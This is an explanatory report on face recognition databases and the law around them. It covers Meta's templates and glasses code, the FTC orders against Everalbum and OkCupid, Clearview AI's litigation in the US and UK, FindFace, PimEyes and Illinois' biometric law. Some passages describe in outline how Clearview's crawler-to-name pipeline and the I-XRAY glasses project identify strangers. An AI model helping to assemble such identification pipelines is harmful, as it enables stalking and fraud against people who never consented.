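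Prosecutors in Shanghai have also acted against a machine in a park that offered visitors free pictures of their "future baby". Guan and Ma (2026) report in *景区商场AI拍照机暗藏哪些安全风险？* that investigators found more than 10,000 photographs on it, some clearly showing the faces of passers-by. The accompanying app's terms required users to accept permanent storage. Li Huaisheng, a law professor in Beijing, said that taking pictures for fun did not meet the public security requirement for face recognition equipment. That requirement may not apply, because the machine generated pictures and did not, as far as the report shows, compare faces to identify people. The operator agreed to delete the data and rewrite its privacy policy. Manufacturers of similar machines told the reporters that theirs generally saved photographs automatically and had no step for asking permission.

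## Facebook, Ever and OkCupid: uploaded photographs used for face recognition

Facebook, the photo-storage app Ever and the dating site OkCupid already held millions of photographs, which people had uploaded to show friends, back up their phones or find a partner. They did not have to film people first, as Kohler's suppliers did. Facebook and Ever used the pictures for face recognition themselves, and OkCupid gave its pictures to another company.

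### Training a network and filling a gallery

A company can use a photograph for face recognition in two ways. One is to train a network. The finished network contains no list of the people it learned from, so nobody can look them up with the network alone. The company can delete the photographs after training and the network will work just as well.

A company can also run a trained network on the photograph and store the resulting template in a gallery, next to a name or an account. Anyone allowed to search the gallery can then find that person. Deleting the template prevents this until somebody makes a new one from the same photograph.

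A company can easily turn its training pictures into a gallery. The pictures are usually labelled by person already, so the company only has to run the trained network over them. If the labels are names, the gallery will include those names.

### Facebook's billion templates

Facebook used photographs in both ways. Its gallery was used for a feature called Tag Suggestions. When somebody uploaded a group photograph, the software made a template of each face, compared it with stored templates of Facebook users, and suggested whom to tag. Users had supplied the names by tagging their friends in earlier pictures.

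The engineers who built DeepFace in 2014 trained it on about 4.4 million Facebook photographs of 4,030 people. By 2021, Facebook's gallery held more than a billion face templates, according to WIRED's *Meta Silently Added Face-Recognition Code for Its Smart Glasses*. Facebook could recognise a large share of its users, although photographs of very few of them had been used to train the 2014 software.

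Three people sued Facebook in Illinois in 2015 over Tag Suggestions, and the combined case moved to a federal court in California. They alleged that Facebook extracted the geometry of users' faces without their knowledge or consent, which Illinois law forbids, according to Akin Gump's *Trending in Social Media Law (Part 1)* (2016). Facebook agreed to pay $650 million, and Judge James Donato approved the settlement in 2021.

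Texas sued in February 2022 (Vanian, 2022, *Texas sues Facebook-parent Meta for allegedly collecting the ‘most intimate data’*). The state's attorney general alleged that the company, by then called Meta, had captured biometric data from uploaded photographs and videos without permission and disclosed personal information to others. He also accused Meta of using the data to train and improve its own technology, according to Digital Watch's *Texas attorney general sues Meta over biometric data collection*. Meta settled for $1.4 billion in 2024. Both cases ended in settlements, so no trial established whether the company had broken either law.

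People who had never joined Facebook had less success in court. Their friends had uploaded pictures of them, and the software had to make a template of each face to check whether it matched a user. Clayton Zellmer sued on their behalf in Illinois. Donato let the case continue but said they would have to prove that Meta had scanned and mapped their faces, according to Courthouse News. Meta eventually won, according to a list of cases in Eric Goldman's blog post *Augmented Reality Filters May Violate Privacy Law* (2024). A federal appeal court held in 2024 that the Illinois law did not cover the temporary templates because they could not identify non-users. Australia's tribunal took a much stricter view of Bunnings' templates, which lasted four milliseconds.

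### What Meta kept in 2021

In 2021 Facebook announced that it would shut down its photo-tagging system and delete the billion face templates. But it kept the DeepFace software, and a spokesman told the New York Times that the company had not ruled out using it in future products.

Users' photographs and tags also remained on Facebook, so Meta could in principle use them with the software to rebuild the gallery. The deletion was still worthwhile, because nobody could search or steal the deleted templates, and Meta would have to make a deliberate and legally risky decision to recreate them.

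### Face recognition in the glasses app

Meta also sells smart glasses with cameras under the Ray-Ban and Oakley brands. In June 2026 WIRED reported that the glasses' companion app, which people had downloaded more than 50 million times, contained code for an unreleased face recognition system called NameTag. Core parts of the system had been in the app since January. In April Meta had said that it would take "a very thoughtful approach" before introducing any such feature.

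The app would have run entirely on the wearer's phone, searching a gallery stored there and notifying the wearer of a match. It would have saved unrecognised faces in a folder marked "pending". Two outside security researchers reproduced key parts of the analysis. One, Cooper Quintin, works for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that had already urged Meta to abandon the idea.

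WIRED could not establish whose faces the gallery would contain. One version of the app invited wearers to "remember the people you met", which suggests that they would build a gallery of acquaintances themselves, without needing Facebook photographs. But the app was also set up to receive gallery updates from Meta, so the company could have sent templates made from pictures of a wearer's Facebook friends, or of many more people, which would have let the glasses name more strangers.

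Meta had also obtained a licence for face recognition software from Rank One, the Denver company whose algorithms NIST tested. WIRED's *Meta Tapped a Pentagon Supplier to Prototype Face Recognition for Its Glasses* reports that the licence allowed up to 10 million templates. That is far more than the number of people one person knows, but the limit does not show how many templates Meta planned to use. Rank One's software was separate from NameTag.

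None of these systems was ever active for users. Meta removed the code on 5 June, one day after the first report. It denied that the report had prompted the removal (Constantin, *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app*, 2026). Andy Stone, its vice president of communications, called the feature purely exploratory (Ars Technica, *One day after discovery, Meta pulls facial recognition code*, 2026).

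An internal document makes this description harder to accept. According to the EFF, the New York Times had reported in February that Meta was considering a launch "during a dynamic political environment", when it expected its critics to be busy with other matters. However, Meta could have planned how to launch the product without having decided to launch it.

### The lawsuit of September 2026

Francisco Alvarez of Illinois, Jeremy Wahl of California and a child of each man sued Meta on 4 September 2026. They allege that Meta used photographs from Facebook and Instagram to train and test NameTag, and to train its image generators, Emu and Muse Image. According to their lawyers, Wexler Boley & Elgersma (2026), they also allege that the glasses could compare faces with biometric information that Meta had taken from uploaded pictures and stored. Sumsub's *Meta Faces Lawsuit Over Alleged Biometric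 Data Collection* (2026) adds that the complaint covers pictures of people who do not use Meta's services.

The plaintiffs therefore accuse Meta of both training a model and building a gallery. WIRED's analysis shows that the recognition code existed and how it would have worked. It does not show which photographs Meta trained the models on, or that Meta had made a new gallery from Facebook or Instagram, so those claims remain allegations.

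The plaintiffs want to represent everyone in the United States whose image somebody uploaded to Facebook or Instagram, or submitted to Meta's image generators, since September 2021. They seek $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each reckless or intentional one, according to AV Club's *More parents sue Meta over how it treats their children*.

Meta says that the lawsuit is "without merit and misrepresents" its work, and that it has been open about using people's information to improve its AI products. It also says that it has not shipped NameTag to consumers, according to The News International's *Meta sued in class-action lawsuit over using Facebook, Instagram photos* (2026). Consumers did receive the code on their phones, but not a working feature. InternetUA's *Фото мільйонів людей в Instagram могли використати в Meta* (2026) reports that Meta also said it had not made a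 final decision about what, if anything, to do with the technology.

Meta has since asked an Illinois federal judge to dismiss what appears to be this case. Law360's *Meta Looks To Toss Facial Data AI Training Claims* gives two of its arguments. One is that Illinois' biometric law does not apply to Meta because it has a financial services subsidiary. The other is that the plaintiffs cannot show that Meta used their particular photographs, which is hard to prove in lawsuits over training. A match can show that someone's picture is in a gallery, but a person usually cannot tell from a finished model whether it was trained on their picture. Meta's records could settle the question, but the plaintiffs are unlikely to see them if the case is dismissed.

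### Ever: from photo storage to Paravision

Ever let people store their photographs and videos online, and used face recognition to group pictures of the same person. Its developer, Everalbum, told users that it would not apply face recognition to their pictures unless they turned it on. The FTC alleged in January 2021 that Everalbum had turned it on automatically for everyone except people in the European Union and three US states, and had given those users no way to turn it off.

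Everalbum had also promised to delete the pictures of people who deactivated their accounts, but according to the FTC, it deleted none of them until at least October 2019. Millar and Marshall write that between September 2017 and August 2019, Everalbum allegedly combined users' pictures with millions of photographs from public sources and trained face recognition software on them. JOLT Digest reports that it sold this software to businesses under the name Ever AI, later Paravision.

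Someone who uploaded family pictures to Ever may therefore have helped to build a product for companies they had never heard of. Ever told NBC News in 2019 that it did not give those companies its users' photographs or identifying information. If that is true, the companies bought a trained network, had to supply their own face databases, and could not have used the software to look up Ever's users.

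### The order to delete the models

The FTC and Everalbum settled, and the order became final later in 2021. It required Everalbum to delete the pictures of people who had deactivated their accounts, the templates it had made from the pictures of users who had not agreed to face recognition, and any models or algorithms it had developed from users' pictures without their express consent. It also required Everalbum to get people's express consent before using their biometric information to develop software in future.

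The last deletion requirement was new, as the FTC had previously let companies keep software they had built with improperly obtained data. If Everalbum had deleted only the photographs, it would have lost little, because a trained network works without them. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, wrote that the company had to "forfeit the fruits of its deception", according to the World Privacy Forum.

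Deleting the whole network also avoids the problem of removing one user's contribution. Each training picture slightly changes many of the numbers in a network, so engineers cannot simply find that contribution and take it out. They can retrain the network without that person's pictures, but deletion, though cruder, is easier to specify in an order.

The order left Everalbum with what it had earned from the software and what its engineers had learned about building such systems. Deleting a developer's copy of a network also does not remove copies that customers have installed on their own computers. A developer can also train a replacement on other pictures before an order takes effect. Paravision said in 2021 that the model it was then selling used no data from Ever users. The order may therefore have hurt the company less than one might expect, though preparing a replacement also cost money.

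Outsiders can hardly check such a deletion, and a single copied file can preserve a model. The remedy probably works best as a warning to companies that have not yet trained a model, because they now risk losing the product as well as the data.

In addition to the FTC order, the use of Ever users' pictures led to a class action under the Illinois law, which Weil notes Paravision settled in February 2021.

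### OkCupid and Clarifai

In 2014 the founder of Clarifai, an image recognition company, asked Maxwell Krohn, a co-founder of the dating site OkCupid, for access to its data to train AI. Several OkCupid executives had invested in Clarifai, according to Global Dating Insights' *Clarifai Deletes 3M OkCupid User Photos After FTC Settlement*. OkCupid gave Clarifai nearly three million user photographs, along with location and other information. The FTC alleges that OkCupid placed no formal or contractual restrictions on how Clarifai could use the data.

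Dating profiles are useful for training software to estimate age and sex because users have already labelled their photographs with both. Clarifai's founder told the New York Times in 2019 that the company had used OkCupid's pictures to build a service that estimated the age, sex and race of faces. There is no public evidence that Clarifai built a gallery for finding OkCupid's users.

OkCupid's privacy policy said it shared personal information only as the policy described, or after telling users and letting them opt out. The policy allowed sharing with service providers, business partners and related companies. The FTC says Clarifai was none of these and that OkCupid neither told users nor let them opt out. When a news story revealed the transfer, OkCupid claimed to users and the media that it was not involved with Clarifai. The FTC also alleges that OkCupid and its affiliate Match tried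 to obstruct the investigation, and the agency had to go to court to make OkCupid hand over information.

The settlement came on 30 March 2026, about 12 years after the transfer. It permanently bars OkCupid and Match from misrepresenting how they collect, use and share personal information. According to PetaPixel's *AI Facial Recognition Firm Deletes Millions of OkCupid User Photos* (2026), the companies admitted no wrongdoing and paid no fine, because the FTC cannot fine companies for a first offence of this kind. Venable's *FTC OkCupid Settlement* (2026) notes that, unlike many earlier privacy orders, this one does not require the companies to run a continuing compliance programme or notify the people affected.

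The FTC did not accuse Clarifai of wrongdoing, and the order binds only OkCupid and Match. But Clarifai certified to the FTC on 7 April that it had deleted the photographs, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*. It told Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office that it had also deleted any models trained on them and had not shared the data with anyone else. Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) reports that some Democrats thought the settlement too weak.

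OkCupid's users formally got much the same deletion as Ever's users did, but by 2026 it probably did Clarifai little harm. Face recognition had improved so much that a model from 2014 would have had little commercial value, and Clarifai had been free to use the pictures for over a decade.

In its cases against Ever and OkCupid, the FTC accused the companies of deceiving people. If OkCupid's policy had clearly said that it might give profile pictures to AI developers, the FTC would have had a much weaker case, even though few users would have read the policy. Meta's claim that it has been open about using people's information would help it against an accusation of deception, but would help less against the Illinois claims, because Illinois law requires written consent.

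### MegaFace and Brainwash

Universities have also built face collections from other people's pictures, mainly so that researchers can train and compare software on the same images. MegaFace, from the University of Washington, contained photographs of nearly 700,000 people from the photo-sharing site Flickr. Many of the photographers had chosen licences that permit reuse, but those licences cover copyright, not whether the people in the pictures, some of them children, had consented. Google and the Chinese companies Tencent and SenseTime tested software on MegaFace, as did NtechLab, the Russian company behind the search service FindFace. The New York Times reported in 2019 that dozens of companies had downloaded the collection.

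Brainwash was a collection of almost 12,000 pictures from a webcam in a San Francisco café of the same name. Stanford researchers published it in the mid-2010s and used it to teach software to detect people's heads in a crowd, not to recognize individuals. The café's customers had not uploaded the pictures themselves. The artist and researcher Adam Harvey found that later users of the pictures included scientists at China's National University of Defense Technology.

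Stanford withdrew Brainwash in 2019, and the University of Washington later stopped distributing MegaFace, but copies remained on other people's computers. Yahoo, which then owned Flickr, had tried to prevent this problem when it released the collection from which MegaFace was made. It gave researchers links to the photographs, so that a picture would disappear from the collection if its owner deleted it. But the Washington team downloaded the pictures and distributed copies, which remained even if the owner deleted the original.

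Microsoft and Duke University withdrew two other collections, MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC, in 2019. *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) found that both were still available through copies and altered versions, and that researchers were still publishing papers based on them. Some of those versions had new names, so a researcher could use the pictures without knowing that the owner had withdrawn them.

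## Clearview AI, FindFace and PimEyes: databases made from photographs on the web

Clearview AI, FindFace and PimEyes built galleries of people who had mostly never heard of them, whereas most of the people whose photographs Facebook and Ever used had accounts with those companies. FindFace searched profiles on one Russian social network, while the other two copied pictures from across the web. The three services work in much the same way but have had very different rules about who may search. Clearview now sells access only to government agencies and their contractors, FindFace was open to the public, and PimEyes accepts almost anyone who pays.

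### From a web page to a name

The most detailed public account of such a database is in the British Upper Tribunal's 2025 judgment in *ICO v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)*. The judgment reproduces a lower tribunal's findings, which were based on evidence from Clearview's chief lawyer.

Clearview's programs, called crawlers, visit web pages and copy the pictures. With each picture they save the address of the page, any caption and, if the page is a social media profile, the name and description on it. Software then looks for faces and discards the pictures that have none. Until 2022 Clearview kept those too. A neural network makes a template of each face. Clearview stores the templates, the pictures and the page addresses in separate databases, with a code that links them.

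A customer searches by uploading a photograph. The software makes a template from it and returns up to 120 similar pictures, most similar first. A green circle marks a very close likeness and an amber circle a weaker one, but there is no percentage, and the customer has to decide whether the pictures show the same person. Each result links to the page it came from. The software has no list of names, but it can help identify a stranger because that page usually gives the person's name, perhaps under a team photograph or on an employer's website.

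The crawlers do not collect pictures from password-protected pages. Many website owners also publish a file to ask crawlers to stay away. Clearview's own general crawler obeys these requests, but the company also buys pictures from contractors whose crawlers ignore them. Because Clearview keeps its own copy of each picture, deleting the original from the web does not remove the copy from the database.

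Clearview's database now holds more than 70 billion pictures, according to Biometric Update's company profile, *Clearview AI*. In late 2021, when it had 10 billion, the company told investors in a presentation that it was on track to have 100 billion within a year, enough to make "almost everyone in the world" identifiable. Donestech's *Clearview AI aims to put almost every human in facial recognition database* describes the presentation, which The Washington Post obtained. Clearview has missed that target by several years. It is also doubtful that 100 billion pictures would be enough, because although that is about 12 for every person alive, some people appear in thousands and others in none. ID Tech Wire reported in 2022 that Clearview did not know how many people its database contained.

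A gallery this big also contains many lookalikes. At one false match in four billion comparisons, roughly the best rate in NIST's mugshot tests, a search of 70 billion faces would return 17 or 18 pictures of strangers. The real number depends on Clearview's threshold and software. The lower tribunal noted that Clearview's algorithm had scored above 99% in a NIST test and that it returns nothing if no picture is similar enough. A customer can't work out from these facts how often the top result is the wrong person. Such mistakes matter more here than in a shop's own watchlist because the customer also gets the wrong person's name and employer.

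### Shops, banks and a grocer's daughter

Clearview is now known for supplying police, but its early customers included private companies. Some wanted to identify people in security camera footage, according to *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation* (Hamilton, 2026), a US federal appeals court decision. In February 2020 hackers stole the company's client list. Fortune (2020) reported that clients outside law enforcement had included Walmart and the NBA, the American basketball league. BuzzFeed News, which obtained the list, also found Macy's, Best Buy, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Madison Square Garden on it. Macy's was a paying customer and had run thousands of searches. Other companies said they were not customers, and in some cases an employee may have tried the app for free.

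With these searches, a shop could use a picture of an unknown thief to learn his name, where he worked and who his friends were, which it cannot learn from Facewatch's shared watchlists. It could have learned the same about any customer from a picture.

At least one grocer used the app for more than catching thieves. John Catsimatidis, who owns the New York supermarket chain Gristedes, told the New York Times in 2020 that he had tried it in a Manhattan shop to catch people stealing ice cream. He had also used it in 2018 when he saw his daughter at a restaurant with a man he did not know. A waiter took the man's picture, and Clearview identified him. The plaintiffs in the case that Hamilton reviewed also allege that Clearview gave access to political allies, including members of Congress. At that time, the main limit on who could search was Clearview's own choice of users.

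### The settlement of 2022

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued Clearview in Illinois, whose biometric law requires written consent. In a May 2022 settlement, Clearview accepted a permanent nationwide ban on giving private parties access to its database, except in compliance with that law.

The exception could matter because the Illinois law does not apply to banks covered by federal financial privacy rules, or to contractors while they are working for state or local government. A bank could therefore still be a customer, but according to Hamilton, Clearview's only customers since the settlement have been federal and state agencies and their contractors.

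The ban concerns the database, so Clearview can still sell face recognition software to a business that supplies its own pictures. ID Tech Wire describes a 2022 product that compares a customer's selfie with their official ID and can also search the client's own gallery. A shop could use software like this for a watchlist, but not to look up a stranger on the web.

Clearview also had to let Illinois residents opt out, and it took its own steps to keep Illinois pictures out of searches. It blocked pictures whose files recorded a location in Illinois and stopped making templates from websites with "Chicago" or "Illinois" in their address. But websites usually strip the location from uploaded pictures. When Clearview checked three billion of its pictures in January 2022, only 2% had a location, according to the Upper Tribunal. A picture of a Chicago woman on a friend's blog hosted in California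 would probably get past both filters.

### A settlement paid in a share of the company

People whose pictures were in the database also brought class actions against Clearview and other defendants, including Macy's. Clearview could not afford a large payment, and a retired judge who mediated the talks warned that continuing the case might bankrupt it. The two sides agreed instead that the class would receive the value of a 23% stake in the company if it went public or was bought. Alternatively, a court-appointed official could sell the stake, or demand 17% of Clearview's revenue since the settlement's final approval, as long as he did so by September 2027.

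The stake was worth about $52 million, based on a valuation of $225 million in January 2024. Illinois residents would get ten shares each, residents of California, New York and Virginia five, and everyone else in the United States one. If ten million people had claimed equal shares instead, each would have received about $5 before legal fees.

Two class members objected that the agreement did nothing to stop Clearview and made the victims' payment depend on the company's success. Public Citizen, the consumer group whose lawyers represented them, said the agreement required people to endorse the activity they were suing over. This is a serious objection, since the class would receive more money if Clearview found more customers for the database containing their faces.

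On 13 July 2026 the appeal court cancelled the approval of the settlement, but for a different reason. Nobody in the negotiations had represented only the people who would get a single share. All eight original class representatives had rejected the deal, and the lawyers had replaced them with four others, each of whom belonged to a group that would get more. Hamilton wrote that the shares might well be fair, but that the court had no way to tell. He found nothing inherently wrong with paying victims in equity or leaving Clearview's business alone, so a new settlement could look much like the old one. The case has gone back to the lower court.

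### Is matching faces monitoring behaviour?

In Britain the dispute is about whether the law applies to Clearview. The Information Commissioner fined the company £7,552,800 in May 2022 and ordered it to stop collecting UK residents' data and to delete the data it already had. UK customers had run 721 searches during a trial that ended in March 2020, but Clearview had no office or current customers in the country. UK data protection law covers such a company if its use of people's data is related to monitoring their behaviour in the UK.

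Clearview says it only matches faces. Its barrister, Anya Proops, argued that monitoring requires doing something with the information, such as analysing it, not just collecting and sorting pictures. She also pointed out that Clearview sorts its pictures by face, not by what people are doing in them.

The lower tribunal partly agreed. It said that a description of behaviour needs a verb, so a person's height or name is not behaviour, but where they are and whom they meet is. In its view, making and sorting templates did not reveal behaviour. But it found that Clearview's customers did monitor people, because example search results showed whether somebody smoked, had children or had been arrested, and that Clearview's work was closely enough related to that monitoring.

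In October 2025 the Upper Tribunal went further and decided that Clearview's own collecting and sorting could count as monitoring. It accepted the Commissioner's comparison with a hotel that leaves a camera running in its lobby. The hotel is monitoring its guests even if nobody watches the recording, because it made the recording so that somebody could. The tribunal also rejected the argument about sorting, because someone who wants to follow people's behaviour would file the information by person, as Clearview does.

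The second point is persuasive, but the hotel comparison is less exact, because a camera records one place continuously while a crawler picks up whatever other people have posted, sometimes years later. The tribunal's broad reading might also seem to cover ordinary search engines, which collect pages about people and let anyone look them up. One difference is purpose, since Clearview arranged its pictures so that customers could find everything about one face. Its marketing presented this as a way to learn about people as well as identify them.

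### Does working for foreign police exempt a company?

The lower tribunal had nevertheless ruled for Clearview in 2023. It thought the law did not cover Clearview's work, because all the company's customers were by then involved in foreign law enforcement or national security. Clearview called the Commissioner's appeal "meritless", according to Biometric Update.

Both sides accept that UK data protection law does not govern what foreign states themselves do with the data, but the Upper Tribunal held that a private supplier does not share that protection. The exemption the lower tribunal had relied on concerns powers that EU member states kept for themselves, not services to foreign governments. In addition, some of Clearview's customers were private contractors, and Clearview had not proved that they were exercising a state's authority.

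The Commissioner argued that nothing in Clearview's processing made it suitable only for state use. Clearview's history supports this, since shops once searched the same kind of database. Tom West of Privacy International, a campaign group that joined the case, argued in the group's *Tribunal Confirms Clearview AI Bound by GDPR* that if such suppliers were exempt, police forces could hand intrusive work to companies that no regulator could reach.

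Clearview appealed again, and the Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK*, sets out three questions from Privacy International's written argument. The first is whether Clearview itself monitors behaviour. Privacy International says Clearview does not claim immunity for its own monitoring, so a yes would end the appeal. If the answer is no, the second question is whether Clearview's work is related to its customers' monitoring. If it is, Clearview can win only if the answer to the third question, whether it escapes the law because those customers are foreign states, is yes.

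No judgment appears to have been published by early December. If the Commissioner wins, the lower tribunal will still have to decide whether Clearview broke the law and whether the fine was justified.

The order to delete data may worry Clearview more than the fine. Clearview has told the court that such an order could end its business, according to *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026). To comply, it would have to work out which of 70 billion pictures show UK residents, and very few of the files contain a location. But this difficulty supports the Commissioner's case as much as it weakens it, because a company that cannot find a country's residents in its database also cannot easily respect their rights.

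### An assistant that continues after the match

A Clearview search returns links to web pages, which an investigator has to read before searching further. In September 2026 WIRED reported that the company was testing an AI assistant, InquiryIQ, to do this work. According to Gulf News' *Clearview tests tool that can find possible addresses, employers, aliases, social accounts*, it starts from a possible match and searches the web for the person's other names, employers, addresses, social media accounts and associates. It then organises the results for the investigator.

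Clearview says the tool is a prototype that it has not released to the police, and that a person would have to verify the results. It also argues that an automatic search can leave a clearer record of how an investigator found something. A clearer record would be useful because a defence lawyer could check it for mistakes.

One mistake can lead to others. Clearview has published no accuracy figures for the tool, but suppose the face match is right 95% of the time, and so is each of three later steps that connect a page to a name, the name to an employer, and the employer to an address. All four would be right only about 81% of the time. If the face match is wrong, the assistant may still find a real person with a real job and address. The resulting profile would be consistent and convincing, and a reviewer who checked only the later steps would find nothing wrong with it.

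A shop cannot buy InquiryIQ, but the method doesn't depend on a police database, and AI agents that can search the web are now widely available. The main obstacle for a private user is getting the first match.

### FindFace and the stereo in the shop window

In 2016, FindFace, from the Moscow company NtechLab, let anyone upload a photograph and search for the same face among profile pictures on VKontakte, Russia's biggest social network. It returned the most likely profile and ten others with similar faces. Because the results were profiles, the user usually got a name immediately and a way to message the person.

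The founders, Artem Kukharenko and Alexander Kabakov, told the Guardian in May 2016 that the service had gained 500,000 users and handled nearly three million searches in two months. They claimed it could search nearly a billion photographs in under a second and identify people in a crowd with 70% reliability. The 70% figure is consistent with NtechLab's result in the MegaFace test, where its software had picked out the right person among a million strangers' pictures about 73% of the time.

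Egor Tsvetkov, a photographer in St Petersburg, took pictures of strangers on the metro and found many of their profiles with FindFace, as an art project to warn people. That April, users of a Russian web forum used FindFace to identify women who had appeared in pornography, and sent the pictures to their families and friends.

Kabakov also had a plan for shops. A camera would record a man looking at a stereo, the shop would find his profile on the social network, and he would see advertisements for stereos over the following days. Unlike Kohler's cameras in China, which gave each visitor a code, this system would have given the shop a visitor's name and a way to reach him even if he had bought nothing and joined no loyalty scheme.

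NtechLab had built the face search that the plan depended on, but there is no good public evidence that a shop ever used it to advertise to visitors in this way. A shop would have needed cameras and a way to show an advertisement to one particular account. At 70% reliability, the system might have failed to identify three in ten visitors correctly, but it could still have been profitable because a misdirected advertisement costs little.

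NtechLab closed the public search service in 2018 and concentrated on work for businesses and governments, including Moscow's camera network. It kept the FindFace name for software that searches galleries the client supplies, as an ordinary shop watchlist system does.

### PimEyes: open to anyone with a card

PimEyes, which two Polish students started in 2017, is the closest equivalent to Clearview that the public can use. A user uploads a picture of a face, ticks a box to accept the terms, and within seconds sees similar faces from across the web. The company says it does not search social networks. Anyone can see the faces for free, but in May 2022 the New York Times reported that links to the pages cost $29.99 a month, and that plans that also helped customers get pictures removed cost up to $299.99.

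The newspaper tried the service on a dozen of its own journalists, with their consent. The service found pictures of all of them, including when the search photograph showed a mask, sunglasses or a face turned away. It also returned wrong results. Michigan Public (2023) shows a series of hits in which the last picture is of somebody else.

PimEyes users are supposed to search only for themselves or for people who have agreed. Giorgi Gobronidze, the Georgian academic who had bought the service, told the New York Times that he relied on users to behave ethically. The search itself did not check whether they did. Michigan Public reports that critics have called PimEyes a tool for stalkers and faulted it for collecting pictures of children and dead people without permission. In October 2023 PimEyes said it had begun blocking searches for children's faces. The block relies on age estimation, so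 it will probably miss some teenagers.

PimEyes's free opt-out may not keep all of a person's pictures out of its search results. Cher Scarlett, an American software engineer, searched for her own face and found explicit pictures from a traumatic time when she was 19. She asked PimEyes to exclude her, and it confirmed that it had. When the New York Times searched for her a month later with her permission, it got more than 100 results, including the explicit pictures. Gobronidze said that an opt-out hides only the pictures that closely resemble the person at the time of the request. The crawler can then find new copies, and a search with a different photograph can bring up pictures that the request missed, so people have to keep opting out. PimEyes also asks for a picture and a redacted identity document, so people have to trust the company with more personal information to opt out.

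Regulators have had trouble reaching PimEyes, which moved its registration from Poland to the Seychelles and later elsewhere. The data protection authority of the German state of Baden-Württemberg began an inquiry in 2021 and opened proceedings for a fine in December 2022. Big Brother Watch complained to the UK's Information Commissioner, also in 2022. The service was still open to the public in autumn 2024. Regulators can do little about PimEyes's customers one by one, because they are individuals who buy over the internet, whereas Clearview has customers that a judge can name and has appeared in court to defend itself.

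### I-XRAY: glasses that looked up strangers

In autumn 2024, two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, demonstrated I-XRAY, a project that combined Meta's camera glasses with PimEyes, a language model and websites that sell people's contact details. When the wearer looked at somebody, a phone could display a possible name, home address and relatives. *Facial Recognition Glasses* (2026), a blog post by the face recognition vendor CaraComp, says the students identified strangers on a train before it reached the next stop.

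In their video, the students approach strangers and use details from the search to pretend they have met before, and some of the strangers believe them. This may be the most worrying part, because a fraudster needs only a few correct details to gain someone's trust.

The students did not publish a controlled test, and a short video mainly shows successes, so the demonstration does not establish how reliably the system worked. The system needed a picture of the person on the open web, a page that named them, and an entry in an American address database, so it would have failed for many people or given the address of somebody with the same name. The demonstration did show that such a system required no advance in face recognition, because every part was already on sale.

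The students said they wanted to make people aware of the risk. They did not release the software, and they published advice on how to opt out of the services it used. Meta supplied only the camera, and its own work on recognising faces through the glasses was separate. A shop assistant wearing glasses linked to similar software could in principle greet a first-time visitor by name. The shop could do this without its own gallery by subscribing to a face search service, although the service's terms forbid this use.

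### Public pictures, free speech and one's own face

Defenders of these databases usually argue that the photographs were already public. Hamilton notes that nobody accused Clearview of getting them by hacking or deception, and that the objectors could not name a statute that its present business clearly violates. That is a fair summary of much of American law, but the EU now bans building face databases by untargeted scraping.

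The defence is strongest for a portrait that somebody posted of themselves under their own name. It is weaker for a picture that a friend or a newspaper posted, because the person in it may not have chosen to publish anything. It also doesn't account for the database making people searchable by face. Before, a stranger who photographed a woman on a train could not have found her among billions of web pages, even though some of them were public. Each page may reveal little, but the template connects them all, so the stranger can search for them with the photograph.

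Clearview has also argued that collecting public pictures and reporting matches is protected speech, as it is for an ordinary search engine. In 2021 an Illinois judge accepted that making templates had some constitutional protection, but refused to dismiss the ACLU's case because she thought the state's consent rule was a justified limit. In Canada in 2025, an Alberta judge found that the province's exception for public information was so narrow that the law restricted free expression too much, since it would also catch ordinary search engines. But he upheld the privacy commissioner's finding that Clearview's own purpose was not reasonable. These decisions suggest that a law restricting the identification of people by their faces is more likely to survive a free-speech challenge than one restricting all copying from the web.

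PimEyes has a different defence, arguing that people need to find out where their own faces appear. Some people do need this, such as someone whose former partner has posted intimate pictures of them, or whose portrait a fraudster is using on a dating site. They cannot ask for a picture to be taken down without knowing where it is, and searching by name will not help if the page does not name them. Scarlett's search did find pictures she wanted removed, although the opt-out then failed her.

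But PimEyes could serve this purpose without letting people search for anyone else, by asking each user for a live selfie and searching only for that face. Companies including Clearview have for years sold software that checks a selfie against a document. Somebody might fool the check with a good fake, lookalikes would still see each other's pictures, and PimEyes would still hold the faces of people who had never agreed to be in its database. However, the check would stop most stalkers, and a shop could no longer upload a picture of a customer who had just walked in.

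## Illinois and the European Union: laws that require consent or forbid scraping

The Illinois law behind the Facebook and Clearview settlements requires companies to get people's written consent before scanning their faces. European Union law forbids most such scans unless an exception applies, and since February 2025 it has also banned building face databases by untargeted scraping. Both make it hard for shops to use face recognition to spot thieves, because thieves will not consent to being scanned.

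### A written release before the scan

Illinois legislators unanimously passed the *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (BIPA) in 2008, in an initiative led by the ACLU of Illinois. Companies were then testing finger scans for payment at grocery stores and petrol stations. According to the act, the main reason for regulating such scans is that people can change a stolen social security number, but not their fingerprints or faces.

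The Act covers a "scan of hand or face geometry", which includes a face template, but it does not cover photographs. Companies have argued that a template made from a photograph is therefore exempt, but federal judges have mostly rejected that argument.

Before a company collects a template, it must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why, and how long it will keep it. The person must then sign a release, which can be electronic. A notice at a shop door might meet the first requirement, but it doesn't provide a signed release.

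The company must also publish a retention policy and destroy the data once it has served its original purpose or three years after the person's last contact with the company, whichever comes first. It may not disclose the data without consent unless the disclosure completes a payment the person asked for, or a law, warrant or subpoena requires it. An Illinois shop therefore could not volunteer its face templates to the police without consent. The company may not sell, lease, trade or otherwise profit from the data, even with the person's consent.

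The Act has no exception for preventing theft either. Its exemption for banks also covers their "affiliates", so a retailer with its own bank might claim the exemption, as Meta is doing on the basis of its financial services subsidiary. The Act also exempts data collected for health care. In July 2026 a federal appeals court revived a case about an eyewear company's online "virtual try-on" tool because deciding whether that exemption applied required more evidence, according to Law360's *7th Circ. Revives BIPA Suit Over Virtual Try-On Tool*.

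The Act is unusual because people can enforce it themselves by suing. A person who wins gets $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or their actual losses if those are greater, plus legal fees. In 2019 the state's supreme court ruled, in a case against the theme park company Six Flags, that people suing do not have to prove any harm beyond the violation itself.

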